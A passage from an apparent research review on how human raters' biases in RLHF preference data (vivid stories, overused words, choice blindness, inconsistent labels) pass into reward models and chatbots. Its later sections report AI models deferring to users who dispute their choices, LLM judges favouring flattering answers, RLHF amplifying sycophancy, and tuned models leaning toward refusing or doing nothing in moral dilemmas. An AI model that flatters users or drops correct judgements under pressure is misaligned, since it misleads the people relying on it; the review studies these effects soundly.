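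| Tone the model was told to use | Share marked as containing a factual error, raters | Share marked, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. They found hardly any in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most there and judged about a quarter of those answers wrong. Hosking and colleagues think the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

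The percentages in the researchers' column are less reliable than they look. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error, across five styles (the other two used simple or complex language). If they divided the examples evenly, each percentage comes from about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The contrast between cautious and assertive answers is large enough to take more seriously, but it would be stronger evidence if the experts hadn't also designed the experiment.

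A separate group of raters gave answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they are harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters rely on what they can see at a glance, and a dramatic opening is one of the most visible parts of an answer.

But an assertive claim need not be vivid. "The risk is 1 in 200" is assertive but contains no story, and in the drug example it is wrong by a factor of ten. On this evidence, raters might miss the error because the claim sounds authoritative. The bias that Hosking and colleagues measured could therefore favour statistics, even false ones, over stories.

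### Words that sound good

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) investigated whether raters' preferences could cause language models to overuse certain words, most notoriously "delve". They compared two versions of Meta's language model Llama, from before and after training on human preferences. The later version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often when continuing medical abstracts.

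They then had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and paired a version containing many of these words with one of similar length containing few. They had already removed "delve" and other notorious words because participants might have recognised them. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After exclusions, participants had chosen the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

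Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every choice as independent, even though each person made up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for repeated choices by the same person and report p < 0.001, but that p-value comes from testing whether the share differs from zero, rather than from 50%. Their numbers imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The preference may be real, but this experiment hasn't established it.

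Raters chose the wordier version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward hadn't planned this comparison, and cautiously suggest that the word stood out and put people off. If so, a device that impresses raters at first could start to annoy them once they recognise it, and the same might happen with dramatic openings.

Juzek and Ward also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may use certain words as a sign of quality. Some texts in their experiment contained an instruction, halfway through, to click the left button, and they excluded 158 of the 400 participants for failing these attention checks. Someone who reads only the first lines of an answer will read about the woman on the bus but may not reach the figure.

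### Smaller clues

Other studies offer weak evidence in both directions. *Tracing How Annotators Think*, a 2025 study of how raters read preference pairs, tracked where people looked. In one pair, a user asks for flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other, which won, contains the phrase "the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is it's used as a weapon". The reader's gaze settled on that phrase. It may have drawn attention because it was vivid, but this is only one example, and people also stare at things they think are mistakes.

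Existing preference data provide mild evidence against the idea that raters favour alarming content. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a little more joy and love in chosen answers and a little more anger in rejected ones. However, an angry tone is unpleasant whether or not the answer is sensational, so a frightening story told in a kind tone could still be rated highly.

People can also enjoy a text without trusting it more. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions reworked by a language model. They tended to prefer the reworked versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but they were divided on trustworthiness, with some clearly favouring the human originals. A single preference between two answers combines all these judgements.

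Answer length makes a vividness effect hard to isolate in existing data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of any feature it analysed, at 5.6 rating points per standard deviation. The figure for lists and headings was 1.9. An anecdote makes an answer longer, so raters who seem to like anecdotes may just like long answers. But statistics fit more easily into lists, which could raise the ratings of answers that use them. Only an experiment that controls both length and formatting can separate these effects from a preference for vivid content.

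### A vivid-or-plain experiment

The drug question could serve as one item in such an experiment. Researchers would write four answers, with or without the woman on the bus, and with either the correct risk (1 in 2,000) or a wrong one (1 in 200). Where the woman is missing, a dry description of an allergic reaction takes up the same space. The prompt contains the trial's numbers, so raters can check the answer without looking anything up. Four of the possible pairs are especially useful:

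| Pair | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Story and right figure, against no story and right figure | How much raters like the story when accuracy is equal |
| No story and right figure, against no story and wrong figure | How often raters choose the right figure when there is no story |
| Story and right figure, against story and wrong figure | Whether the story makes the error harder to notice |
| Story and wrong figure, against no story and right figure | Whether raters give up accuracy for the story |

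In the top row, neither answer is wrong, so a rater who chooses the story may simply prefer it. In the bottom row, the answer with the story is false, but choosing it could still reflect taste if the rater noticed the error and liked the story enough to choose it anyway.

The choice formula from the start of this report can roughly separate these possibilities. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer with a story when both figures are right (odds of 1.5 to 1), and 80% choose the right figure when neither answer has a story (odds of 4 to 1). If the story and the figure affect choices separately, the odds of choosing the story with the wrong figure over the plain, correct answer are 1.5/4, or 0.375, which is a share of about 27%. Without a story, 20% of raters choose the wrong figure, so a preference for stories that doesn't change how raters judge the figures would add about seven percentage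 points of wrong choices.

If the real share turned out to be 45%, taste couldn't explain it, and the story would probably be distracting raters from the figure. The third row can be used to check this, because both answers there contain the same story, so liking it gives raters no reason to prefer either. If only 65% of raters choose the right figure there, compared with 80% when neither answer has a story, the story has made the error harder to notice.

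As with the disease question, raters could also say afterwards which figure was correct. Any who noticed the tenfold error in the medical advice and still chose the story have put engaging writing ahead of accuracy, and few patients would agree with that choice.

The same materials can test whether the story makes the reaction seem more common. Each person in a separate group would read just one answer, with the correct figure, and then estimate how many of 10,000 patients would have a severe reaction (the correct number is 5). If people who read about the woman on the bus say 20 and people who read the dry description say 5, the story has made the reaction seem more common, as the availability heuristic predicts. If both sets of readers say 5 and raters still prefer the story, something else must explain their preference.

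A single drug question would only show how raters react to one story about a woman on a bus. The questions should also cover dull topics, such as the failure rate of a phone battery, because Freling and colleagues' results suggest that stories do worse there. Some raters should imagine that they are the patient, and others that they are judging an answer for a stranger. Like any measurement of a small preference, the study would need balanced positions, careful matching and several hundred raters.

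### When the vivid answer is better

If two answers both give the correct risk, a rater's preference for the one with a story may be more than taste, because that answer could help the user more. A user with an appointment next week has to remember the answer until then, and in an experiment by Graeber and colleagues, most of a statistic's effect on people faded within a day. They recommend adding anecdotes that are relevant to the figures and consistent with them.

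Stories may also suit users who want to change their behaviour. Someone who asks for help to stop smoking probably knows the statistics already, and stories seem to change intentions more than statistics do. The story of the woman on the bus can be useful too. A severe allergic reaction is rare, but a patient who has one needs to recognise it quickly, and "her throat swelled shut" is easier to remember than a list of symptoms.

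If one in 2,000 patients has a severe reaction to a drug, an answer whose only example is that patient leaves the reader with a misleading picture, even if the correct figure follows. A patient who had no severe reaction would be more representative but less interesting to read about.

An answer can be vivid without this problem if it makes the statistic itself easy to picture. For example, it could ask the user to imagine 2,000 people in a concert hall who all take the drug, one of whom has a severe reaction. This is concrete and accurate without being alarming. Adding it to the experiment as a third version would show whether raters want drama or just something they can picture. If they like the concert hall version as much as the one about the woman on the bus, developers could provide vivid answers without exaggerating the danger.

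## Would raters give the same answer if asked differently?

A rater who picks the story about the woman on the bus today might pick the plain answer next week, or after a small change in the question. Developers would train on whichever choice they happened to record. Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question twice, months apart.

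Some of these are non-attitudes, answers with no opinion behind them, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others are constructed preferences, opinions that people form while answering. Ghafouri and colleagues found likely examples of both in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. One rater saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The user had written "Hello" and the chatbot had asked how it could help, so the scores probably don't reflect a real opinion. Another rater gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. That rater may have had a decent reason each time, since the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

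Even the greeting isn't proof of a non-attitude. If other answers were on the screen, the rater may have scored it relative to those.

### Swapping the chosen answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Psychologists had already found that people often don't, an effect called choice blindness. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People missed 87% of the swaps and often explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

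Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, and each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After ten of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants one answer alone on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them why. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants missed or ignored 91% of the 200 swaps. The 18 objections came from 11 people. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

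Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they matched, and then checked the results.

| What the participant wrote | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| A reason that matched the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that matched the rejected answer on the screen | 21% |
| Something too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

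### Weak preference or weak memory?

Participants may miss a swap because they barely preferred one answer to the other. But participants with a firm preference can also miss it if they forget which answer they chose or don't read the new page.

The second row of the table suggests that many people didn't read the page. They remembered the answer they had chosen well enough to write about it, and apparently trusted the website to show it. The 21% who praised the rejected answer are better evidence of weak preferences, although they may have just done as the page asked and found something good to say about the text it showed them.

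Nine participants noticed the swaps but didn't object during the task, and described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have had little to notice, because Wu allowed pairs that differed in as little as about a tenth of their text.

Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is some sign that preferences on these pairs were weak. If every pair has a more popular answer, and everyone picks it with the same probability, that probability would be about 67% (0.67² + 0.33² ≈ 0.56). But this is agreement between different people, which could also be low because they had firm but opposite preferences.

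A retest would separate the two explanations. Researchers could show people the same pairs a week later, ask them to choose again, and then ask which answer they picked the first time. Someone who picks the same answer but has forgotten their first choice has a stable preference and a poor memory. Wu didn't run a retest, and Alsagheer and colleagues ran one with only ten participants.

The swap came after participants had clicked on the answer they wanted, and ordinary rating software records that click. So whichever explanation is right, 91% isn't the share of labels that are wrong. The experiment does suggest that a written reason is a poor check on a choice, since people can write a plausible one for an answer they rejected.

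### The same trick on language models

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine of the models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an easier task than the human participants, because their original choice was still in the conversation.

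In another version, the models gave their choice without reasons. Four of the fifteen then accepted the false claim significantly more often. The rise from near zero to over 50% described in Wu's abstract was for a single model, DeepSeek-R1. Six models caught nearly every false claim in both versions.

Open disagreement was much more effective at changing the models' choices. When Wu correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. These models deferred to the user rather than losing track of what they had chosen. That is a different weakness, and it matters less if a judge gives a single verdict and nobody argues with it.

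### How many wrong labels can a reward model take?

In a third experiment, without raters, Wu swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in the Anthropic dataset and trained reward models on the result. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped. For one with 2 billion, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs where the chosen answer scored higher, changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

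Wu treats this as damage that the usual accuracy check fails to detect. Under the choice formula, the damage seems milder. If 75% of raters prefer an answer and a random 20% of the labels are swapped, 65% of the labels will still favour it (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The gap in value falls from 1.1 to 0.6, but the better answer stays ahead, as it would at any random swap rate below 50%. Accuracy stays high because the ranking mostly stays the same. The smaller gap still matters, because later training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

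Random swaps are also the least harmful kind of error. When Wu instead swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, almost nothing useful was left in the scores. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on close pairs, so real errors would do more damage than random ones. The evidence linking choice blindness to close pairs comes from the language models, though, and Wu classed a model's preference as "weak" if it disagreed with the human label, which is a poor measure of how strong the preference was.

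Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on unaltered labels. The reward model trained with 50% of labels swapped did no better than a random pick, as expected, because swapping half the labels makes them random. Yet its own scores for its picks kept rising as it got more answers to choose from. This happens even with random scores, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of any 8 of them. A team that looks only at its own reward model's scores will therefore see them rise even if the picks aren't getting better.

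### Inconsistent scores in real datasets

Wu chose the error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how unstable real labels are. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to measure this instability in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They paired items that had very similar prompts and were rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

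The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the chatbot's answers weren't identical, so the rater may have had good reason to score them differently. An appendix also gives a rate of 55%, based on 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and doesn't explain why the two rates differ.

In the 44 clearest cases, a rater gave different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, 4 to be carelessness or confusion, and 1 to be a genuine but unsettled view. They classed all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone might have about them. That is a sensible guess, but they didn't check it with the raters.

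In PluriHarms, the researchers found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

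About the same share of raters changed their scores a lot for the app as for the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the wording changed from "ignoring alarms" to maximising power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Most of those score changes were downward, and the average fell by 15 points, with one rater going from 100 to 0. More raters would reduce the noise in the app scores, but for the reactor they would only give a more precise estimate of the wording effect.

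### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if a project kept only its consistent raters. This time they measured consistency differently. For each type of harm, they divided how much a rater's scores varied by how much random sets of the same rater's scores varied. They split the raters at the median.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than those of the less consistent half. The abstract presents this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

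The abstract also reports that filtering raters by consistency flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half did so on 11. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, 18.6% matches the two counts added together, and keeping only the consistent raters flips about 11%. Using a random half of the raters would also flip some verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

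A bigger problem is that the measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty run from mild to horrific. One rater scores them all 90, and another scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 in order of severity. The second rater has made finer distinctions without contradicting themselves, but will probably count as less consistent. This could also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because if a rater gives everything in a category a high score, those scores can't vary much.

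Filtering could therefore remove a point of view along with the noise. If 60 of 100 raters find a prompt acceptable and 40 find it harmful, a filter that drops 35 of the first group and 15 of the second leaves 25 on each side, which turns a clear majority into a tie. A legitimate minority view could disappear in the same way. Age, sex, ethnicity and politics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so the remaining group could look as diverse as before. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

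### When a wavering answer is still useful

A rater who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference. There is a good case for training on it, because the choice formula was designed for such raters. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences.

Such a person would look unreliable on a retest, repeating their own choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin. In the cheapest check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, each rater sees at least 15 to 20 items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. With 20 repeats, the consistency score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a project couldn't reliably distinguish a rater with a weak preference from one who flips a coin. It would do better to use repeats to find topics on which most raters change their answers than to dismiss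 individual raters.

Non-attitudes do limited harm as long as they are random. If half of the raters have no opinion and guess, a 75% preference among the others appears as 62.5% in the data, which is weaker but still favors the same answer. Non-attitudes can reverse the result when raters without opinions follow the same cue. If half of the raters have no opinion and pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, while three-quarters of the others prefer the shorter one, the longer answer wins with 62.5% of the votes.

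Besides repeating items, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest rewording them, reversing the order of the answers, and asking several questions about the same value. Rewording and reversing are the best ways to catch shared cues. None of these checks would detect raters who understand the question differently, because one may take "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting, and each can still answer consistently.

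### What raters believe about the system

A rater whose wishes stay the same can still choose differently after learning something new. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied this with pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. A rater who trusts the car might choose the faster drive, while one who expects it to make mistakes has reason to prefer the cautious one.

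Before comparing any videos, some participants saw the car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and some saw neither. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. Those who saw the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who saw the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. The analysis also included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

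Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car's ability, but the availability heuristic could also produce it. A video of a different car crashing would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would make crashes memorable without revealing anything about the car in the test.

They also simulated raters in a small grid world with cliffs. When half of the agent's moves were random, training on the choices of a rater who knew this gave an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for a rater who assumed no moves were random. But when 10% of moves were random, the rater who assumed none were produced a better agent than the rater who knew the true rate.

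Misunderstanding the environment has a clearer effect. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people, mostly students, helped plan a route to a cookie for a character called Elfie the Elf. The researchers randomly told them either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery near the cliffs. The participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, correcting a route by dragging points on it, and placing obstacles to make Elfie replan. They never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't find out whether what they had been told was true.

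The instructions shifted people's feedback by about one standard deviation, with no significant difference between the three kinds. People who heard that the ground was slippery favoured routes away from the edge. Changes in how likely they thought Elfie was to slip accounted for about 56% of the shift when the pictures showed grass and 33% when they showed ice. The rest may come from people doing what they thought the researchers wanted, or from the researchers measuring belief with a single five-point question.

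All the participants wanted to get the cookie and avoid the cliffs. A developer who didn't know what they believed would wrongly conclude that some of them preferred longer walks. Developers could make the same mistake with chatbot ratings. A rater who wrongly thinks a drug is dangerous may choose an alarming answer about it, even though they want the same thing from an answer as a well-informed rater. This is an inference, because neither experiment used written answers.

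### A survey with a rulebook

Survey researchers have methods for finding out how a question affects its answers. In *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that AI developers could use such methods to collect better training data. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat RLHF as a kind of survey. They studied OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selects and instructs raters. They conclude that RLHF falls short of survey standards in how it defines the population, makes sure it measures what it is meant to, combines the answers and interprets them.

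They also argue that RLHF is partly content moderation, because companies tell raters in advance what counts as a good answer. Such instructions would ruin an opinion poll, but moderators need them. This complicates the consistency checks, because a rater who follows a guide that asks for warmth may choose the warm answer however the question appears, and pass every check without preferring warmth. The label then reflects the company's preference, so calling it a human preference is misleading. Using the company's preference may be acceptable if the company publishes the guide, but D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current disclosure is too limited for outsiders to judge.

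### Could distress change what raters reward?

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* extends the argument to how raters feel while they work. It proposes that raters under sustained strain, such as from reading about abuse or suicide all day, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to advice.

The idea that strain makes raters favor comforting answers is an untested hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, and the paper states that it has no direct evidence from people who compare answers. As an illustration, the paper supposes that 20% of labels come from strained raters and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. An even split would then become 53–47, and detecting a shift that small would take about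 2,200 independent comparisons.

If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validation should grow with time spent on distressing material, though only companies with records of each rater's work can check this. Finished models should also offer extra comfort mostly in answers about grief, loneliness or crisis, and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. That pattern would be weak evidence by itself, because a company may deliberately train its model to comfort people who are upset.

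An experiment on raters would be more informative. A company could randomly assign the order of the work it already gives them, so that some compare a standard set of answers before a block of distressing material and others after it. If the second group chose validating answers more often, the company would know that order affects its labels, though it couldn't learn the effect of months of such work from a single shift.

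## Do raters' biases pass into the trained model?

A bias that many raters share will normally pass into a reward model, because the model learns to predict what raters choose. The next stage of training can make the bias much stronger. It is harder to show that a particular bias in a chatbot came from its raters, because language models also pick up human biases from the text they are first trained on.

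### A bonus for vividness

Suppose that, for the user with the drug question, the plain answer (a risk of 1 in 2,000) is better than the story of the woman on the bus by 0.5 on the scale of the choice formula. With β = 1, raters who responded only to that difference would choose the story 38% of the time. Now suppose that raters also add 0.8 to an answer for being vivid. The story leads by 0.3, and they choose it 57% of the time:

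- without the bonus: logistic(−0.5) = 0.38
- with the bonus: logistic(−0.5 + 0.8) = 0.57

I.e. the bonus changes about 20 choices in every 100. These values are invented for illustration.

The reward model then learns a gap of ln(0.57/0.43), or about 0.3, in favour of the story. Hiring more raters makes the 57% estimate more precise, but it can't show how much of the gap is bias, because many reward functions fit the same preference data, however large the sample, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains.

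The bonus reverses the ranking only on close pairs, where the plain answer's true lead is below 0.8. If the plain answer is better by 1.5, raters choose the story 33% of the time instead of 18%, but the plain answer still gets the higher score.

### How training enlarges a small lead

When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

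new odds of the story = old odds × exp(reward gap / λ)

(Many papers write β for this penalty, but it is unrelated to the rationality parameter.) With a gap of 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. The table shows the effect on a model that tells the story in 20% of its answers before training.

| Penalty, λ | Share of answers with the story, biased raters | Share with the story, unbiased raters |
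|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 4.5% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 99% | about 0.001% |

If 57% of raters prefer the story, the trained model can tell it nearly every time. A weaker penalty helps if the reward model ranks the two answers correctly and otherwise does harm.

Training can amplify even a slight lean in this way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* traces the effect through a hypothetical example in which strained raters shift an even split to 53–47 in favor of the comforting answer. That split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With λ = 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the comforting one 77% of the time after training.

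Developers can also have the language model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model itself. If 20% of its answers contain the story and those always score highest, the highest-scoring answer will contain it 59% of the time when chosen from 4 answers and 97% when chosen from 16. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of reweighting the starting model's answers, and shows that a trait becomes more common if it is over-represented among the high-scoring ones.

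The same paper gives an exception. Real scores vary within each group, and under strong optimisation a few high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest. If the best plain answers score higher than any story, the share of stories could rise at first and then fall.

The table also describes an ideal result that real training may not reach, since developers can stop early. The meaning of λ = 0.1 depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing λ by ten. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real RLHF systems.

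### Do reward models share raters' tastes?

If a reward model only reproduced its raters' preferences, it would reward the same features they prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* with five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. They made 100 pairs for each feature, and three people judged each pair. Most of the judges were Prolific workers who had passed the site's test for AI tasks, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves.

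They then scored the same pairs with four open reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

| Feature added | Share of pairs where it won, reward models | Share where it won, people |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | slightly below people | about 50% |

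The reward models' scores were far more favorable to padding and jargon than people's judgments were. For lists, the models' preferences matched people's, both overall and on most individual pairs. For flattery, the overall totals were similar, but the models' preferences differed from the majority's on about 40% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

In their abstract, Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the signs matter more than the ratio because they show that people, on average, leaned slightly against what the reward models favoured.

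To find the source of the reward models' preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Raters may have chosen the answers with jargon because those answers also had expert content, which the rewrites removed. In that case, a reward model that learned to score the jargon itself would overrate it, even though no rater had liked jargon for its own sake.

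The reward models' preference for length is harder to explain. The dislike of padding fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that raters may be rewarding information rather than length itself. If so, longer answers should have won more often in the training data than among the new judges, but the correlation between length and choice was about the same in both. The reward models may have inherited some of this preference from the language models they were built on.

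When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human raters with an LLM judge could therefore strengthen a bias toward flattery that the raters barely have.

### How common are cognitive biases in finished models?

*The Bias is in the Details* tested 45 language models for eight cognitive biases that psychologists study in people, collecting more than 2.8 million responses. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of responses were consistent with the bias being tested. Larger models generally gave fewer such responses.

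Availability bias was one of the easier biases for the models to avoid. In an example question, someone planning a trip recalls a friend's turbulent flight and asks whether flying or driving is safer. Microsoft's phi-4 avoided the biased answer to such questions 95% of the time, and its smaller Phi-3.5-mini 78%. Adding detail to the question cut availability errors by up to 14.9%.

The upper end of the range probably overstates the problem. In one example, an electrician and a therapist are dressed differently, one in overalls and the other in a dress shirt, and guessing that the therapist is wearing the shirt counts as bias. But clothes are evidence of someone's job, and with one person from each profession there is no base rate to neglect. In another, it counts as bias to take a guaranteed 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, which a cautious person might do for good reason. These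 examples illustrate representativeness and prospect theory, which were among the biases models seemed most susceptible to.

The newest models tested date from 2025. The comparison does not show where the biases came from. A model could have learned from news stories to overestimate the danger of flying before any rater saw its answers.

### Before and after tuning

One way to find the source of a bias is to test the same model before and after the later stages of training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues did this in *Instructed to Bias* (2023), using models that are now several generations old. One of the three biases they tested was the certainty effect, the extra attraction of a sure thing. A model might choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, and then between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. If it chose the $3,000 option in 90% of the first kind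 of question and 70% of the second, its bias score was the difference, 0.20.

Belief bias means accepting a bad argument because its conclusion sounds true. For example, "all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. The researchers compared the models' answers to such arguments with their answers to arguments of the same form about made-up objects.

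| Model | Later training | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

"Instructions" here means instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests paired with good responses. The jump from 0.24 to 0.67 looks like an effect of human feedback, and Itzhak and colleagues say at one point that RLHF amplifies biases. They are more cautious in their limitations section, because OpenAI hadn't published enough about how the two DaVinci models differed. Flan-T5 shows that belief bias can appear without RLHF.

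The original models may have scored zero because they couldn't follow the questions, not because they reasoned well. On the third bias, the decoy effect, where an inferior third product shifts the choice between two others, GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last. In the GPT-3 family, accuracy on the logic problems rose together with belief bias, so tuning may have taught the models to do the task as humans do, including making the same mistakes.

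In a follow-up, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining, the original learning from large amounts of text, from those of tuning. They tuned two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Scores should be more alike among models tuned on the same instructions if the biases came from the instructions, or among models with the same pretraining if they came from pretraining.

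The models' starting points mattered more than their instructions. Grouping the models by starting point scored 0.104 on a measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no grouping. Grouping them by instructions scored 0.028, and random groups scored 0.014. Tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had made showed the same pattern.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But a score of 0.104 is low, so most of the variation follows neither grouping neatly. OLMo and T5 also differ in design as well as in training text. More importantly for the question of raters' biases, the experiment swapped instruction datasets but used no preference pairs. Human feedback could still matter more than pretraining, even if pretraining matters more than instructions.

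### Moral advice

Choosing between action and inaction is a better test of what chatbot training adds, because the models and people choose differently. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 285 Americans and four language models 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they more often favoured doing nothing.

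In the other conflicts, such as whether to stay in a job you hate that helps many people, the human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. When it required only carrying on as before, they chose it 99.25% of the time, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

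Two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, repeated the comparison with reworded dilemmas and with everyday ones from Reddit. The models were also biased towards the word "no". In the Reddit dilemmas, asking about an act and then about not doing it changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

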